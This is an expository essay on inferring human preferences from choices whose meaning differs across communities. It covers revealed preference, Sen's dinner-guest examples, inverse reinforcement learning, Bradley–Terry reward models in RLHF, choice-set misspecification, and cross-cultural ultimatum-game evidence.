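# Inferring human preferences from choices whose meaning varies across communities

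## What can a choice tell us about what a person wants?

Preference inference is the attempt to work out what people want from what they choose, rate or do. Economists have done this since the 1930s using records of prices and purchases. Computer scientists took it up later, and AI companies now rely on it to train chatbots to give answers that people like. In every version, an observer infers a ranking they cannot see from an act they can see, using some assumption about what the act means. That assumption is easy to overlook when everyone involved shares the same habits, but it can lead to wrong conclusions when they don't, because the same act can mean different things in different communities.

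A *preference* is a person's ranking of outcomes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) describes it as a subjective comparative evaluation, meaning that it belongs to somebody and compares one thing with another, as when Ana prefers tea to water. A *choice* is the act of picking one of the options on offer, and it may or may not express the chooser's preference. A *reward function* is a rule that gives each outcome or course of action a number, with higher numbers for those the person ranks higher. Programs represent preferences this way because a computer can search for high numbers.

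*Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) infers a reward function from observed behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and looks for behaviour that earns a high score. An early paper under that name is Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2000). Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis's *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning* (2011) explicitly recasts the problem as one of eliciting preferences. Their method takes observations of an agent and returns a probability distribution over what that agent might prefer.

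*Preference learning* fits a reward function to comparisons or ratings. Typically, an *annotator*, someone a developer pays or asks to judge AI outputs, reads two answers to the same question and marks the better one. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), the developer then uses the fitted reward function to train a model to produce answers like those annotators marked as better.

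Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, a research brief from the Technical University of Munich, notes that most AI systems in large-scale use rest on a further assumption, that a system which behaves in line with human preferences will also behave in line with human values. Critics usually attack this step from preferences to values. Decades before anyone trained a chatbot, economists were already arguing about an earlier step, the one from choices to preferences.

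### Revealed preference

The economist Paul Samuelson introduced the idea of revealed preference in 1938. In his Nobel lecture, *Maximum Principles in Analytical Economics*, Samuelson (1970) recalled being bothered by the existing theory of the consumer. Economists held that people act to maximise their utility, or satisfaction. When pressed to explain what utility was, they answered that people would presumably not have acted as they did unless it maximised their satisfaction. Samuelson remarked that removing the empty term leaves "people do what they do". He wanted a theory that observations of price and quantity could refute.

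Samuelson treated purchases as showing the buyer's ranking. If a shopper buys one basket when another would have cost her less, she has shown that she ranks the first above the second. Suppose tea costs 1 coin a packet and fruit 2 coins a piece, and she buys 2 packets and 4 pieces for 10 coins, although 4 packets and 2 pieces would have cost only 8. Next month the two prices swap, and she buys the 4 packets and 2 pieces, again for 10 coins, although her old basket would have cost 8. She has now shown that she ranks each basket above the other, which is impossible under a single ranking. In symbols, with prices P and quantities Q in two situations, a maximising consumer's choices can never satisfy both P₁·Q₂ < P₁·Q₁ and P₂·Q₁ < P₂·Q₂. Samuelson called this restriction the Weak Axiom of Revealed Preference. It also had a practical use, since according to Econlib's *Paul Anthony Samuelson*,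 he wanted to tell from a consumer's choices whether a change in prices had left her better off.

The same reasoning applies outside the shop. Theorists write C(S) for whatever a person picks from a set S of available options. When an observer has to guess what those options were, the guess is called the *choice set*, and the observer's conclusions can depend heavily on it. The simplest way to get a ranking from choices, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is to count X as at least as good as Y if the person has ever picked X from a set that also contained Y. The Weak Axiom then becomes a condition on pairs of choices. As Gekker (2002) puts it in *Nonmonotonic Reasoning and the Foundations of Rational Choice*, someone who chooses X and rejects Y should not, on another occasion, choose Y and reject X while X is still available.

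In 1938, Samuelson suggested using choices to define preferences as well as to measure them, with no reference to mental states. According to the encyclopedia, most economists did not go that far, though the debate continues. Behaviourists treat a preference as a pattern in a person's actual or potential choices. Mentalists reply that preferences are states of mind and choices are actions, and that a person's choices depend on what she believes will happen as well as what she wants to happen.

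The dispute matters here because, on a strict behaviourist view, preferences are nothing more than patterns of choice, so a choice cannot misrepresent a preference. Anyone who wants an assistant, human or artificial, to bring people what they would be glad to have needs the mentalist distinction between preferences and choices, at least as a working assumption.

### The last apple

The most influential attack on reading choices by themselves came from another economist, Amartya Sen. Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, argued that nobody can determine whether a set of choices is consistent without referring to something outside the choices, such as the chooser's objectives, values or norms. (A *norm* is a shared expectation about what one should do, and it can drive behaviour whatever the person wants.)

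Bossert and Suzumura (2008), in *External Norms and Rationality of Choice*, quote the example he built the argument on. A guest at a dinner table faces a fruit basket with one apple left in it. She can take the apple or take nothing, and she takes nothing. Had the basket held two apples, she would have taken one. Written out, her choices are:

- C({nothing, apple}) = {nothing}
- C({nothing, apple, second apple}) = {apple}

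The guest would like an apple but thinks it rude to take the last one, as any reader with similar table manners sees at once. An observer who counts only fruit must call her inconsistent, because she had the same two options at both tables and took nothing at the first but an apple at the second. The simple rule for extracting a ranking also gets her wrong. It ranks taking nothing at least as high as taking an apple because of her first choice, and the reverse because of her second, which wrongly implies that she is indifferent between them.

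The contradiction is at least a warning, which an observer who only ever saw the table with one apple would not get. That observer would confidently record that this guest prefers to go without an apple.

In Sen's second example, a distant acquaintance invites someone to tea, and she accepts rather than stay at home. On another occasion the acquaintance offers a choice of tea or cocaine, and she stays at home. She would never have taken the cocaine, yet adding it to the menu reverses her choice between tea and staying at home. She chooses differently because she learns something about her host from the longer menu, not because of manners. Sen called this effect the epistemic value of the menu. Gekker notes that Sen made the same case against purely internal tests of consistency in later work, including *Maximization and the Act of Choice* (1997).

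How much this damages the axiom depends partly on how often such cases arise. Gekker reports a reply by the economist Kaushik Basu, who pointed out that facts must be able to contradict any axiom with explanatory power, so a few dinner guests whose choices violate this one are not necessarily a reason to abandon it. Basu guessed that the exceptions would not be marginal in political economy. That was only a guess about a different domain, but for anyone who builds a system on the axiom, the frequency of such cases is also an empirical question, and the answer may vary with the setting.

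### Describing the options more finely

The standard defence of revealed preference is that Sen described the options badly. "Taking the apple" covers two different options, "taking the last apple" and "taking one of two apples". A person may prefer taking one of two apples to taking nothing, but prefer taking nothing to taking the last apple. Described this way, the guest's choices fit a single ranking.

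Bossert and Suzumura apply the same approach to the invitation, using terms Bossert had developed earlier. The menu lists "tea", but the visitor cares about the consequence, which could be either tea in a house presumed free of cocaine or tea in a house where people take it. She ranks the first above staying at home and the second below. While the menu offers only tea, either consequence is possible, and she may think the gamble worth taking. Once cocaine is on the menu, only the worse consequence remains, so she stays at home, even though her preferences have not changed.

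This seems right as a defence of the guest's rationality, but it is less help to someone who has to *learn* her preferences, because the finer description relies on facts that her choices do not contain. The record "one apple, took nothing" does not show that she declined the apple because it was the last one. Her reason could have been its colour or the hour. And if an observer may split options without limit, so that every option on every menu counts as unique, then no two choices can conflict and the Weak Axiom forbids nothing, which is the emptiness Samuelson set out to escape.

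In Bossert and Suzumura's repair, the missing knowledge enters as a list of prohibited pairs that represents the norm. Each pair consists of a set of options and an option that one must not pick from that set. For the dinner guest, the list has one entry: from {nothing, apple}, do not pick the apple. A choice then implies only that the chosen option ranks at least as high as the *permitted* alternatives. This leads to the same conclusions a fellow guest would have reached. At the first table, taking nothing is the only permitted option, so her choice doesn't show how she ranks apples. At the second table, every option is permitted and she takes an apple, so she ranks an apple at least as high as going without.

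The theory, however, takes the list of prohibitions as an input. Bossert and Suzumura require only that the list leave at least one permitted option in every set. Suppose the guest comes from a place where leaving a full basket untouched insults the cook. The list still has one entry, but it is now: from {nothing, apple, second apple}, do not pick nothing. The second table then shows only that she took one apple rather than the other, while the first table, where she was free, shows that she would rather have nothing. Under this rule, the same two choices reveal a guest who does not want an apple and ate one out of duty. Both readings satisfy the formal theory, so one has to know which rule she was following to pick between them.

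Gekker's alternative borrows a form of logic that AI researchers devised for conclusions that people draw by default and withdraw when they learn more. For example, people assume that a bird flies until they hear that it is a penguin. In the same way, the visitor normally accepts tea but declines it if there is also cocaine. This is a natural way to write down her standard of behaviour, but it also depends on someone already knowing that standard.

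Basu had a second reply, which Gekker also describes, and it comes closest to the problem that communities pose. Suppose the acquaintance never offers cocaine but happens to turn some up while rummaging through a bag. The visitor chooses tea the first time and going home the second. Those were the only two options both times, so a longer menu can't explain the change. No choice function can describe these choices, because a choice function must return one answer for each set of options. The situation changed in a way that wasn't included in the description of the options. Machine learning researchers constantly meet this problem, which they call *hidden context*, meaning anything that affects a person's choice but isn't available to the program that learns from that choice.

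### Tea in two villages

The identity of the chooser can also be hidden context. For example, hosts in two villages might offer visitors tea. In the first village, a guest who declines does not want any. In the second, everyone declines the first offer, whether or not they want tea, because accepting at once would look greedy. The host then offers again, and the guest answers according to what she wants. A traveller who records only the responses to first offers will write "offered tea, declined" in both villages. That entry is good evidence about the guest's preference in the first village but no evidence in the second.

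The *meaning of a choice* here is what someone who knows the local conventions can infer from it about the chooser's preferences. A *community* is a group of people who share conventions for reading one another's choices. A nation, a village, a profession or a family can be a community, and most people belong to several.

Existing methods already allow for choices that are misleading because people make mistakes, but guests in the second village are not making mistakes. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis found that they could determine an agent's preferences accurately even when the agent pursued them imperfectly. Methods for studying people need this tolerance. Li cites a study by Cettolin and Riedl in which about half the participants in two decision experiments chose in ways that standard models of rational preference do not allow. The polite guest, however, is pursuing her tea competently, since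 she declines because she expects a second offer. Treating her refusal as a mistake is as wrong as taking it at face value.

Communities can also differ in what their people want. Suppose both villages follow the plain convention, where no means no, but people in one of them do not care much for tea. Refusals will be more common there, and the traveller who concludes that these villagers want less tea will be right. The polite village and the plain-spoken one, by contrast, may have guests with identical tastes and differ only in what a first refusal means.

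A good host serves less tea in a village that likes it less. If two villages like tea equally but a first refusal is only politeness in one of them, the host should serve as much tea in both and ask twice in that one. A host who mistakes politeness for lack of thirst leaves guests without a drink they would have enjoyed. The opposite mistake leads the host to keep pressing tea on people who have already said no. Real communities may well differ in both respects. One village may be both fonder of tea and slower to accept it, and then the count of first refusals mixes the two differences.

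## How do the standard methods read a choice, and do they assume it means the same everywhere?

The traveller in the two tea villages needs a rule for getting from "declined" in a notebook to what the guest wanted. A program that learns from people needs one too, called a *choice model*. It gives the probability of each choice a person could make if she had a particular reward function. The program then works backwards from her actual choice to the reward functions that would have made it likely. Whoever builds the program normally fixes the choice model in advance, so the program infers what people want under that reading of their choices and does not learn the reading itself.

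### Inverse reinforcement learning

Ng and Russell assumed that the observed person behaves optimally. If a person crosses a room by walking around a rug, and she always takes the route she ranks highest, her reward function must score that route at least as high as every alternative. Each alternative gives the observer one inequality. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) applies this to a small grid with a rug and a goal, where a single demonstration rules out every reward function under which walking on the rug is good, dirtying it is good or reaching the goal is bad.

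Many reward functions pass such tests. One that scores every route zero fits any evidence, because it makes all routes equally good. Ng and Russell therefore first described the whole set of reward functions for which a given way of behaving is optimal, and then derived algorithms. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis describe one of Ng and Russell's solutions, a linear program (a standard way to maximise a quantity subject to inequalities) that picks the reward function with the widest gap between the best action and the second best. They also point out that it works poorly without a good estimate of everything the person would do, including in situations she rarely enters, and that in some problems two actions tie for best, so there is no gap to widen.

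People sometimes take the second-best route, and under strict inequalities one such lapse can rule out a person's true reward function. Bayesian versions of IRL deal with this by weighing many candidate reward functions. In Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis's basic procedure, the program randomly draws a candidate reward function and a number for how consistently the person pursues it. It works out how such a person would act in each situation and computes how probable the recorded actions would have been. It then keeps or drops the candidate by comparing that probability with that of the last candidate it kept. After many rounds, the kept candidates show how plausible different reward functions are.

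Maximum-entropy IRL starts from the averages of features the researcher chooses, such as how often a person steps on the rug and how often she reaches the goal. Many patterns of behaviour would match the recorded averages, and the method selects the most random of them so as to assume nothing beyond the averages. The tutorial *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) explains that when the reward is a weighted sum of the features, this problem is the mathematical dual of finding the weights that make the data most probable, given that the person chooses by an exponential formula called the Boltzmann model. The Bayesian versions use the same model to describe how a slightly inconsistent person acts.

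### Comparisons and RLHF

RLHF usually starts with demonstrations as well. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a review for statisticians, describes a pipeline in which developers first train a language model to imitate answers that people have written. Good answers are expensive to write, and qualities such as tone or harmlessness rarely have a single correct form. Judging which of two answers is better is much easier, so developers next collect comparisons from annotators.

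The formula that links comparisons to rewards is the Bradley–Terry model, which some writers call Bradley–Terry–Luce:

P(A beats B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))] = σ(r(A) − r(B))

Here A and B are two answers to the same question, r(A) and r(B) are their rewards, and P(A beats B) is the probability that the annotator marks A as better. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) turns any difference in reward into a probability between 0 and 1, where exp(x) is e (about 2.718) raised to the power x. If the rewards are equal, the annotator is equally likely to pick either answer. If they differ by 1, the annotator picks the higher-reward answer with probability 0.73, and if they differ by 2, with probability 0.88.

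Liu and colleagues take an example from PRISM, a dataset of people's judgements on answers from several language models. When someone asks who the president of South Africa is, one model answers "Jacob Zuma". The other names Cyril Ramaphosa, says that this is as of its last update, and recommends checking recent sources. The person prefers the longer answer. If the reward function scores the shorter answer at 0.5 and the longer one at 1.5, the formula gives her choice a probability of 0.73, and training adjusts the function to raise that probability. The program fits all the comparisons at once, to find the reward function that makes the whole set of choices as probable as possible. The label doesn't show whether she liked the correct name, the caution or the length. The program has to infer that, if it can, from which features recur in the preferred answers.

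Adding ten points to every answer's reward would not change any probability, so the comparisons determine only differences in reward. Those differences are enough for the last step, in which the developers train the language model to give answers with high reward while a penalty keeps it close to the model they started from. Direct preference optimisation, a popular shortcut, skips the separate reward function and adjusts the language model directly from the comparisons. Liu and colleagues note that it makes the same assumptions about how people choose, including the Bradley–Terry link.

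Long before anyone applied these models to chatbots, psychologists used them to study how people tell one stimulus from another, and transport economists used them to study how people travel around cities, according to Zeng and colleagues. One standard derivation assumes that a person perceives the reward of each option plus a random error, and picks the option with the higher total. If the errors are independent and follow a particular bell-like curve, the Gumbel distribution, the Bradley–Terry formula follows exactly. The derivation therefore treats every departure from a person's ranking as random error, although departures caused by good manners follow a pattern.

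### Reward-rational choice

Jeon and colleagues showed that one scheme covers most of the ways researchers had been learning rewards from people. They treat each piece of feedback as an approximately rational choice given the person's reward function, even when she does not think of herself as choosing. To use the scheme, a researcher has to specify the choice set, which contains the options available to the person, and a *grounding function*, which maps each option to the behaviour or outcome it stands for. The grounding function is necessary because a reward function scores outcomes, and a word or button press isn't an outcome.

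| Feedback | Choice set | What each option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The two behaviours on show | Itself |
| Demonstration | Every behaviour the person could have demonstrated | Itself |
| Switching the robot off | Switch it off, or do nothing | The robot stays where it is, or carries on as planned |
| Reward or punishment | Reward, or punish | What the robot did, or what the person had expected it to do |
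| Instruction in words | All the instructions that suit the task | Any behaviour consistent with the words |
| State of a room | All the states the room could be in | Any past behaviour that would have left it that way |

The Boltzmann model then gives the probability of each choice:

P(c | r, C) = exp(β · r(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β · r(ψ(c′)))

In this formula, c is the option the person chose and C is the choice set. The grounding function ψ maps each option to the outcome it stands for, so r(ψ(c)) is the reward of the outcome that c stands for. Σ adds up the terms for every option c′ in C, including c, so the probabilities sum to 1. The rationality parameter is β. When β is 0, the person picks at random. As β grows, she picks the best option more reliably, and in the limit the formula turns back into the strict inequalities of early IRL. With two options that stand for themselves and β set to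 1, the formula is the Bradley–Terry model.

The program learns from a choice by applying Bayes' rule. It multiplies the prior probability of each reward function by the probability that a person with that reward function would have made this choice, then rescales the results to sum to 1. If there are several pieces of feedback and they are independent given the reward function, the program multiplies in the probability of each one.

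The idea that one must know something about the speaker to read the signal was part of the scheme from the start. A robot told not to go into the water could obey by standing still. Jeon and colleagues point out that a person who wanted it to stand still would have said that instead, and a program that compares the instruction with the alternatives takes this into account. They also cite experiments in which people rewarded and punished a robot according to how well it did relative to their expectations, which is why punishment stands for "less than I expected" in the table.

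Researchers still build on the scheme. In *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026) apply it to demonstrations, comparisons, corrections and emergency stops. They find that demonstrations narrow down the reward fastest when feedback is scarce, while comparisons narrow it down furthest when feedback is unlimited. In *MAVRL*, Baur, Metz and colleagues (2026) likewise treat several kinds of feedback as evidence about one shared reward function, with a separate probability formula for each kind. Both methods interpret feedback according to its kind and aim to recover a single reward function.

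### Three offers of tea

We can apply the formula to a refusal in the tea villages, using invented numbers. The guest's choice set has two options, accept or refuse. On the literal reading, accepting means having tea and refusing means going without. Going without has a reward of 0, and tea has a reward of +1 for guests who want it and −1 for guests who don't. The rationality parameter is 2, and before the offer both kinds of guest are equally likely.

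A guest who wants tea then refuses with probability 1/(1 + exp(2)), or 0.12, and one who does not want it refuses with probability 0.88. After one refusal, the literal reader assigns a probability of 0.88 to the guest not wanting tea, which is sensible in the plain-spoken village.

In the polite village, nearly everybody refuses a first offer. Suppose guests who want tea refuse with probability 0.95, and those who don't want it refuse with probability 0.97. If both kinds of guest are equally likely, Bayes' rule gives a probability of 0.97/(0.97 + 0.95), or about 0.505, that a guest who refuses doesn't want tea. For someone who knows the convention, the refusal raises that probability by only half a percentage point.

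Suppose guests who want tea refuse the host's second offer with probability 0.80, and guests who do not want tea refuse it with probability 0.90. At the third offer, these probabilities are 0.10 and 0.90, because by then everyone can answer frankly. The literal reader still treats every refusal like the first.

| What the guest does | Literal reader: probability that she does not want tea | Reader who knows the convention |
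|---|---|---|
| Refuses once | 0.88 | 0.505 |
| Refuses twice | 0.98 | 0.53 |
| Refuses three times | 0.998 | 0.91 |
| Refuses twice, then accepts | 0.88 | 0.11 |

Both readers reach much the same conclusion after three refusals. The informed reader gets almost all her evidence from the third, which would have taken her to 0.90 on its own. The literal reader was already nearly certain before the third offer. If the host had stopped after two offers, he would have served no tea to a guest who was about as likely as not to want some.

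The guest who gives in at the third offer has said no twice and yes once, so the literal reader concludes that, on balance, she doesn't want tea. Anyone from the village would understand that she was asking for a cup. More data of the same kind won't correct the literal reader's mistake, because each further guest who behaves this way makes him surer that people in this village dislike tea.

To specify the Boltzmann model, a researcher has to decide what the options were, what each one stands for and how reliably the person picks the best one. To fit the model to a dataset, the researcher also has to decide whose choices to pool. In each of these four decisions, the researcher can end up assuming that a choice means the same thing everywhere.

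### The options a person was choosing among

The observer can see the choice set in a comparison, but has to supply it for demonstrations, purchases and most everyday acts. Zeng and colleagues say the model is limited because it assumes complete information about the available choices, and Jeon and colleagues call an implicit choice set risky for the same reason. Communities can differ over which options are open. If nobody may refuse an elder's offer, acceptance is the only option in the choice set. The formula then gives it a probability of 1 whatever the guest wants, so the observer should learn nothing from it.

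Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, measured how much worse reward inference gets when a robot is wrong about which options a person considered. They begin with a shopper who buys an expensive, flashy packet of peanuts because she never noticed the cheaper packet with more peanuts. A robot that assumes she considered both will conclude that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

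Freedman and colleagues ran their experiment with simulated people in four 20-by-20 grid worlds, where a traveller goes from one corner towards the opposite one and some squares contain lava. The simulated person picked the best route in her choice set. A simulated robot then updated its beliefs about her reward function twice, once using her real choice set and once using a wrong one. Freedman and colleagues used the true reward function to score the behaviour that each set of beliefs would lead to, and defined regret as the amount lost by using the wrong choice set. They drew the choice sets at random and sorted the errors into five classes by how the real and wrong sets overlapped and which of them contained the best option.

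The median regret was 0 in every class, so the wrong choice set usually made no difference to what the robot would do. In some cases a robot with the wrong set did better by luck. Freedman and colleagues proved that gains and losses cancel out on average if the person would pick the same route from either set and each set is as likely to be the person's as the robot's.

Nearly all the harm fell in one class, where the best option was in the robot's set but not the person's, and the person had options that the robot's set left out. Mean regret in this class was 2.06 and the maximum was 24.7, compared with maximums of 1.2 and 1.6 in the two most similar classes. A person in this position picks the best of the poor options she has. If every other option in the robot's set is better than the one she picked, she appears to have chosen the worst, and the robot infers roughly the opposite of what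 she wants.

A dinner guest can end up in the same position if custom forbids her to refuse tea outright, so that she may take only half a cup or a full one. Suppose she dislikes tea and takes half. An observer who believes that her options were half a cup or none sees her choosing tea over no tea. If half a cup is half as good as a full one for someone who likes tea, and half as bad for someone who dislikes it, and β is still 2, the observer puts the probability that she likes tea at 0.73. With the correct choice set, the observer would instead put the probability that she dislikes tea at 0.73.

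Freedman and colleagues suggest that a robot should err towards assuming a large choice set. In the example, this helps only partly. An observer who lists all three options (none, half and full) finds half a cup equally likely from both kinds of guest, so his estimate stays at 0.50. He avoids the wrong conclusion but learns nothing from a choice that a local would have learned something from.

These were simulations, and Freedman and colleagues describe randomly drawn choice sets as unrealistic, but they also tested a misunderstanding that a person could plausibly have. Since "goal" can also mean "end", a person showing a robot a good route may consider only routes that finish at the goal, whereas the robot treats the goal as one feature among several. In a fifth grid, this misunderstanding left the person with a long route through lava, and the robot inferred that she had rejected a lava-free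 route that stopped elsewhere, which produced a regret of 0.67. The simulations don't measure how often real communities differ over their options, but in this case a small mistake about a person's options was enough to reverse the conclusion.

### What the choice stands for

In the tea example, the literal reader's grounding function mapped "no" to "no tea". In the polite village, "no" to a first offer means "ask me again". A modeler can put that meaning into the model and leave the rest unchanged.

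Tea is still worth +1 or −1, with β at 2. A guest who refuses will get a second offer, and can have tea then if she wants it. A guest who accepts at once gets tea but looks greedy, which lowers the value of accepting by 1.5 (also an invented figure). For a guest who wants tea, refusing is now worth 1 and accepting −0.5, so she refuses with probability 0.95. For a guest who doesn't, refusing is worth 0 and accepting −2.5, so she refuses with probability 0.99. After one refusal, the probability that the guest does not want tea is therefore 0.51, very close to the informed reader's answer.

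So the Boltzmann formula itself is not at fault. IRL even suits this case, because it commonly scores an action by the total reward the person can expect after it, which would include tea that arrives with the second offer. But the observer must know that the second offer is coming. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis explicitly make the usual assumption that the preferences are unknown but the workings of the environment are known. In a village with its own manners, what happens after a refusal is part of the environment, and a stranger does not know it. The observer must also realize that looking greedy matters to people. Defenders of revealed preference answered Sen by adding this kind of detail to the description of the options, which requires the same local knowledge.

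The entry for punishment in the table of feedback has the same weakness. If punishment means "less than I expected", the program needs information about what the person expected. Suppose two trainers want the same thing from a robot, but one comes from a workplace where adequate work earns praise and the other from a workplace where it earns a reprimand. They will send opposite signals about the same adequate performance.

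### How reliably a person picks the best option

Lowering β accounts for how weak a single refusal is as evidence in the polite village, but it understates the evidence from an acceptance. With β at about 0.02, one refusal gives the correct probability of 0.505 that the guest does not want tea. But the same β makes an acceptance equally weak evidence. On the figures above, guests accept the first offer with probability 0.05 if they want tea and 0.03 if they don't, so a guest who accepts wants tea with probability 0.625.

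A more basic problem is that no value of β in the Boltzmann model has both groups refusing nearly always. With tea at +1 or −1 and nothing else in the reward function, the two refusal probabilities always sum to 1. If guests who don't want tea refuse 88 per cent of the time, those who want it must refuse 12 per cent of the time, and if one group is at 50 per cent, so is the other. Changing β only makes people more or less erratic, whereas the villagers are very consistent. At the third offer their behaviour fits the literal model exactly, with β at about 2.2, so the same people would have to be almost random at one moment and quite reliable a few moments later.

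Zeng and colleagues give a variant of the Boltzmann model that can represent habit. In it, a person starts from a default pattern of behaviour and departs from it only as far as the reward makes this worthwhile. The probability of choosing c is proportional to π₀(c) · exp(β · r(c)), where π₀(c) is how often the person would choose c by default. A default of refusing 96 per cent of first offers, with β at about 0.27, reproduces both 0.95 and 0.97. In RLHF, developers use this variant to keep the language model close to its starting point, but they interpret an annotator's choices with plain Bradley–Terry, which has no term for what people in her position usually say.

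### Whose choices go together

All of these settings could differ between communities. For a person in community k, the probability of choice c would then be P(c | r_k, C_k, ψ_k, β_k), where each community has its own reward function, choice set, grounding function and rationality parameter. The mathematics allows this, but it is harder to say whether choices alone could ever reveal all four. The polite village would have the same r as the village next door but a different ψ, while a village that cared less for tea would have a different r but the same ψ.

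In ordinary practice, developers drop the k. Liu and colleagues write that the standard preference model "implicitly assumes homogeneous feedback", meaning that all annotators share the same underlying mechanism and that a comparison follows the same probabilities whoever makes it. A developer who pools everyone's comparisons and fits one reward function therefore assumes that the annotators want the same things and express them in the same way. Liu and colleagues warn that this assumption can bias the result.

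Several methods relax the assumption that one model fits everyone. Some give each annotator a separate β, the parameter for how reliably choices follow the reward r, and so give some people's comparisons more weight than others'. Newer work lets β vary with the type of question or the annotator's background. Other methods fit personalised reward functions. All of these change r or β but keep the rest of the Bradley–Terry reading of a choice. If an annotator marks the blunter answer as worse because he must not be seen to endorse rudeness, these methods would treat him as unreliable or as disliking bluntness.

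The textbook treatment shows how natural it seems to assume that a choice means the same everywhere. Zeng and colleagues illustrate preference data with a student answering a professor's email about a late assignment. The preferred answer apologizes and explains, and the rejected one is "Just say you were busy." They write that the preferred response clearly aligns with human values of politeness and professionalism. Few readers would disagree with the choice, but the explanation generalizes from one labeled pair to the values of humans in general, and how much apology is polite depends on where the student and the professor are.

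### How common is the single reading?

The broadest count comes from Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*. They started from four highly cited papers on learning from human feedback and on training language-model assistants, and collected 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cite them. They sorted these by number of citations, discarded papers that mention value alignment only in passing, and kept 94. Five of the co-authors read the papers, two to each, and answered thirteen questions about how each paper treats human values.

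They found that 91 per cent of the papers identified no specific group whose values the system should follow. They judged that 82 per cent use preferences as a stand-in for values, 79 per cent neither define nor describe values, 87 per cent rely on maximising a utility function (the economist's counterpart of a reward function), and 53 per cent treat values as static. Only 3 per cent gave what anthropologists call a thick description, which describes what people value within the setting where they live by it. One of the four starting papers, by Ouyang and colleagues, was among the few that did identify a group. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that their procedure aligned GPT-3 with the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their own labellers and researchers.

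Some of these figures are more reliable than others. Smart and colleagues put overall agreement between readers at around 85 per cent, but their figures for the individual questions average about 70 per cent. Two readers agreed only 51 per cent of the time on whether a paper treats values as static or changing, so the 53 per cent is little better than a guess. The counts that matter most here are more reliable. Readers agreed in about 86 per cent of cases on whether a paper works with preferences or principles, and in 80 per cent on whether it specifies whose values it means. Even on these two questions, agreement beyond chance was moderate at best, partly because almost all the papers fell into the same category.

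The sample is also skewed towards RLHF. Three of the four starting papers are landmarks of RLHF and the fourth comes from the same line of work, so papers that cite them were likely to use preferences and maximise a reward. Smart and colleagues acknowledge this for utility maximisation, which is built into the method. The sample also stops in 2024, so it misses most of the recent work on personalised rewards.

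The review is indirect evidence that the standard methods assume a choice means the same thing in every community. A paper that names no group is unlikely to model how choices differ in meaning between groups, so the 91 per cent figure suggests that community-specific choice models are not widely used. But the review's thirteen questions are about values, and none asks whether a paper allows two groups to express the same preference in different ways.

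## Do communities really attach different meanings to the same choice?

Developers who pool everyone's choices do no harm if people everywhere want the same things and express them in the same way. The tea villages are imaginary, so they can't settle whether real communities differ in their conventions. Researchers can easily show that people in different places choose differently, but those people may simply want different things. To show that the same choice has different meanings, researchers need evidence of what people want that doesn't come from the choice itself, or an explanation from local people of what the choice conveys.

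### Turning down money

In the ultimatum game, a two-player bargaining experiment, the experimenter provisionally gives a sum of money to the proposer, who offers part of it to the responder. If the responder accepts, the proposer keeps the rest. If the responder rejects the offer, neither gets anything. They play once, and neither learns who the other is. If both care only about their own takings, and each knows this about the other, the responder should accept any positive offer and the proposer should make the smallest one possible. But university students most often offer half, and they reject offers of 20 per cent about half the time.

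Henrich, Boyd and colleagues (2005) studied the game outside universities in *"Economic man" in cross-cultural perspective*, which expands on a shorter report, *In Search of Homo Economicus*. Twelve field researchers ran it with 564 pairs of people in fifteen small-scale societies of foragers, herders and farmers, for stakes worth a day's local wages or more. Average offers ranged from about a quarter of the money, among the Quichua of Ecuador and the Machiguenga of Peru, to well over half, among the whale hunters of Lamalera in Indonesia. Responders varied as much. The Tsimane of Bolivia accepted all 70 offers they received, although nearly half were for 30 per cent or less, while the Hadza of Tanzania rejected 9 of the 21 offers of a fifth or less.

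The oddest results came from two peoples of Papua New Guinea, the Au and the Gnau. Many proposers there offered more than half, and responders turned down offers above half nearly as often as offers below it. The Au rejected 8 of 30 offers and the Gnau 10 of 25. Refusing an offer of 60 per cent doesn't fit the usual explanation for students' refusals, which is that they give up money to punish a mean offer.

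Henrich and colleagues suggest that gift-giving customs explain these refusals. People in Au and Gnau villages, and throughout Melanesia, seek status by giving gifts. Anyone who accepts a gift, even an unsolicited one, is strongly obliged to repay it. Until he does, he ranks below the giver, who may demand repayment at an awkward time or in an unwelcome form, such as a political alliance. People therefore often refuse very large gifts. A responder who grew up with this custom and turned down 60 per cent of the pot may have been avoiding a debt, in which case his refusal is not evidence that he didn't want the money.

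They suggest cautiously that people may have acquired "values, preferences, or expectations" that explain both the high offers and the refusals. That wording leaves open whether the choice meant something different to these players or they wanted something different, and the record of offers and refusals would look the same either way. If players took the offer for a gift with strings attached, accepting it meant something different in Papua New Guinea than it does among students in Pittsburgh. If they understood the rules exactly as students do but disliked owing anything, even to a stranger who could never collect, the difference was in their preferences.

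Interviews with the players might have cleared this up, but researchers who interviewed people about the game in most of the fifteen societies did not do so among the Au and Gnau. The evidence is also sparse, since four of the 18 refusals were of offers of a fifth or less, leaving at most 14 of offers above half, and one anthropologist ran all the games. If some players had misunderstood the rules, that would also produce refusals unrelated to the size of the offer. Henrich and colleagues think misunderstanding is unlikely to have affected their results much, because most experimenters tested players beforehand and left out those who struggled.

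When the paper came out, the commentary *Economic models are not evolutionary models* (2005) also questioned whether players can stay anonymous in small, close-knit groups. Henrich and colleagues describe Au and Gnau villages as places where people eat in public and find it nearly impossible to keep a secret. If responders expected the proposer's name to come out, refusing 60 per cent was a sensible way to avoid a real debt. The objection weakens any claim about how selfish people are towards strangers, but it makes the gift explanation more plausible.

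Generous offers are ambiguous too, since a proposer may be kind or may fear refusal. Henrich and colleagues calculated which offer would earn a proposer the most, given how responders in her society behaved, and repeated the calculation 1,000 times on resampled data. In six of the groups, the average offer was only slightly above the most pessimistic of these estimates. Another commentary, *Economic man* (2005), discusses this point and argues for paying more attention to the limits of people's rationality.

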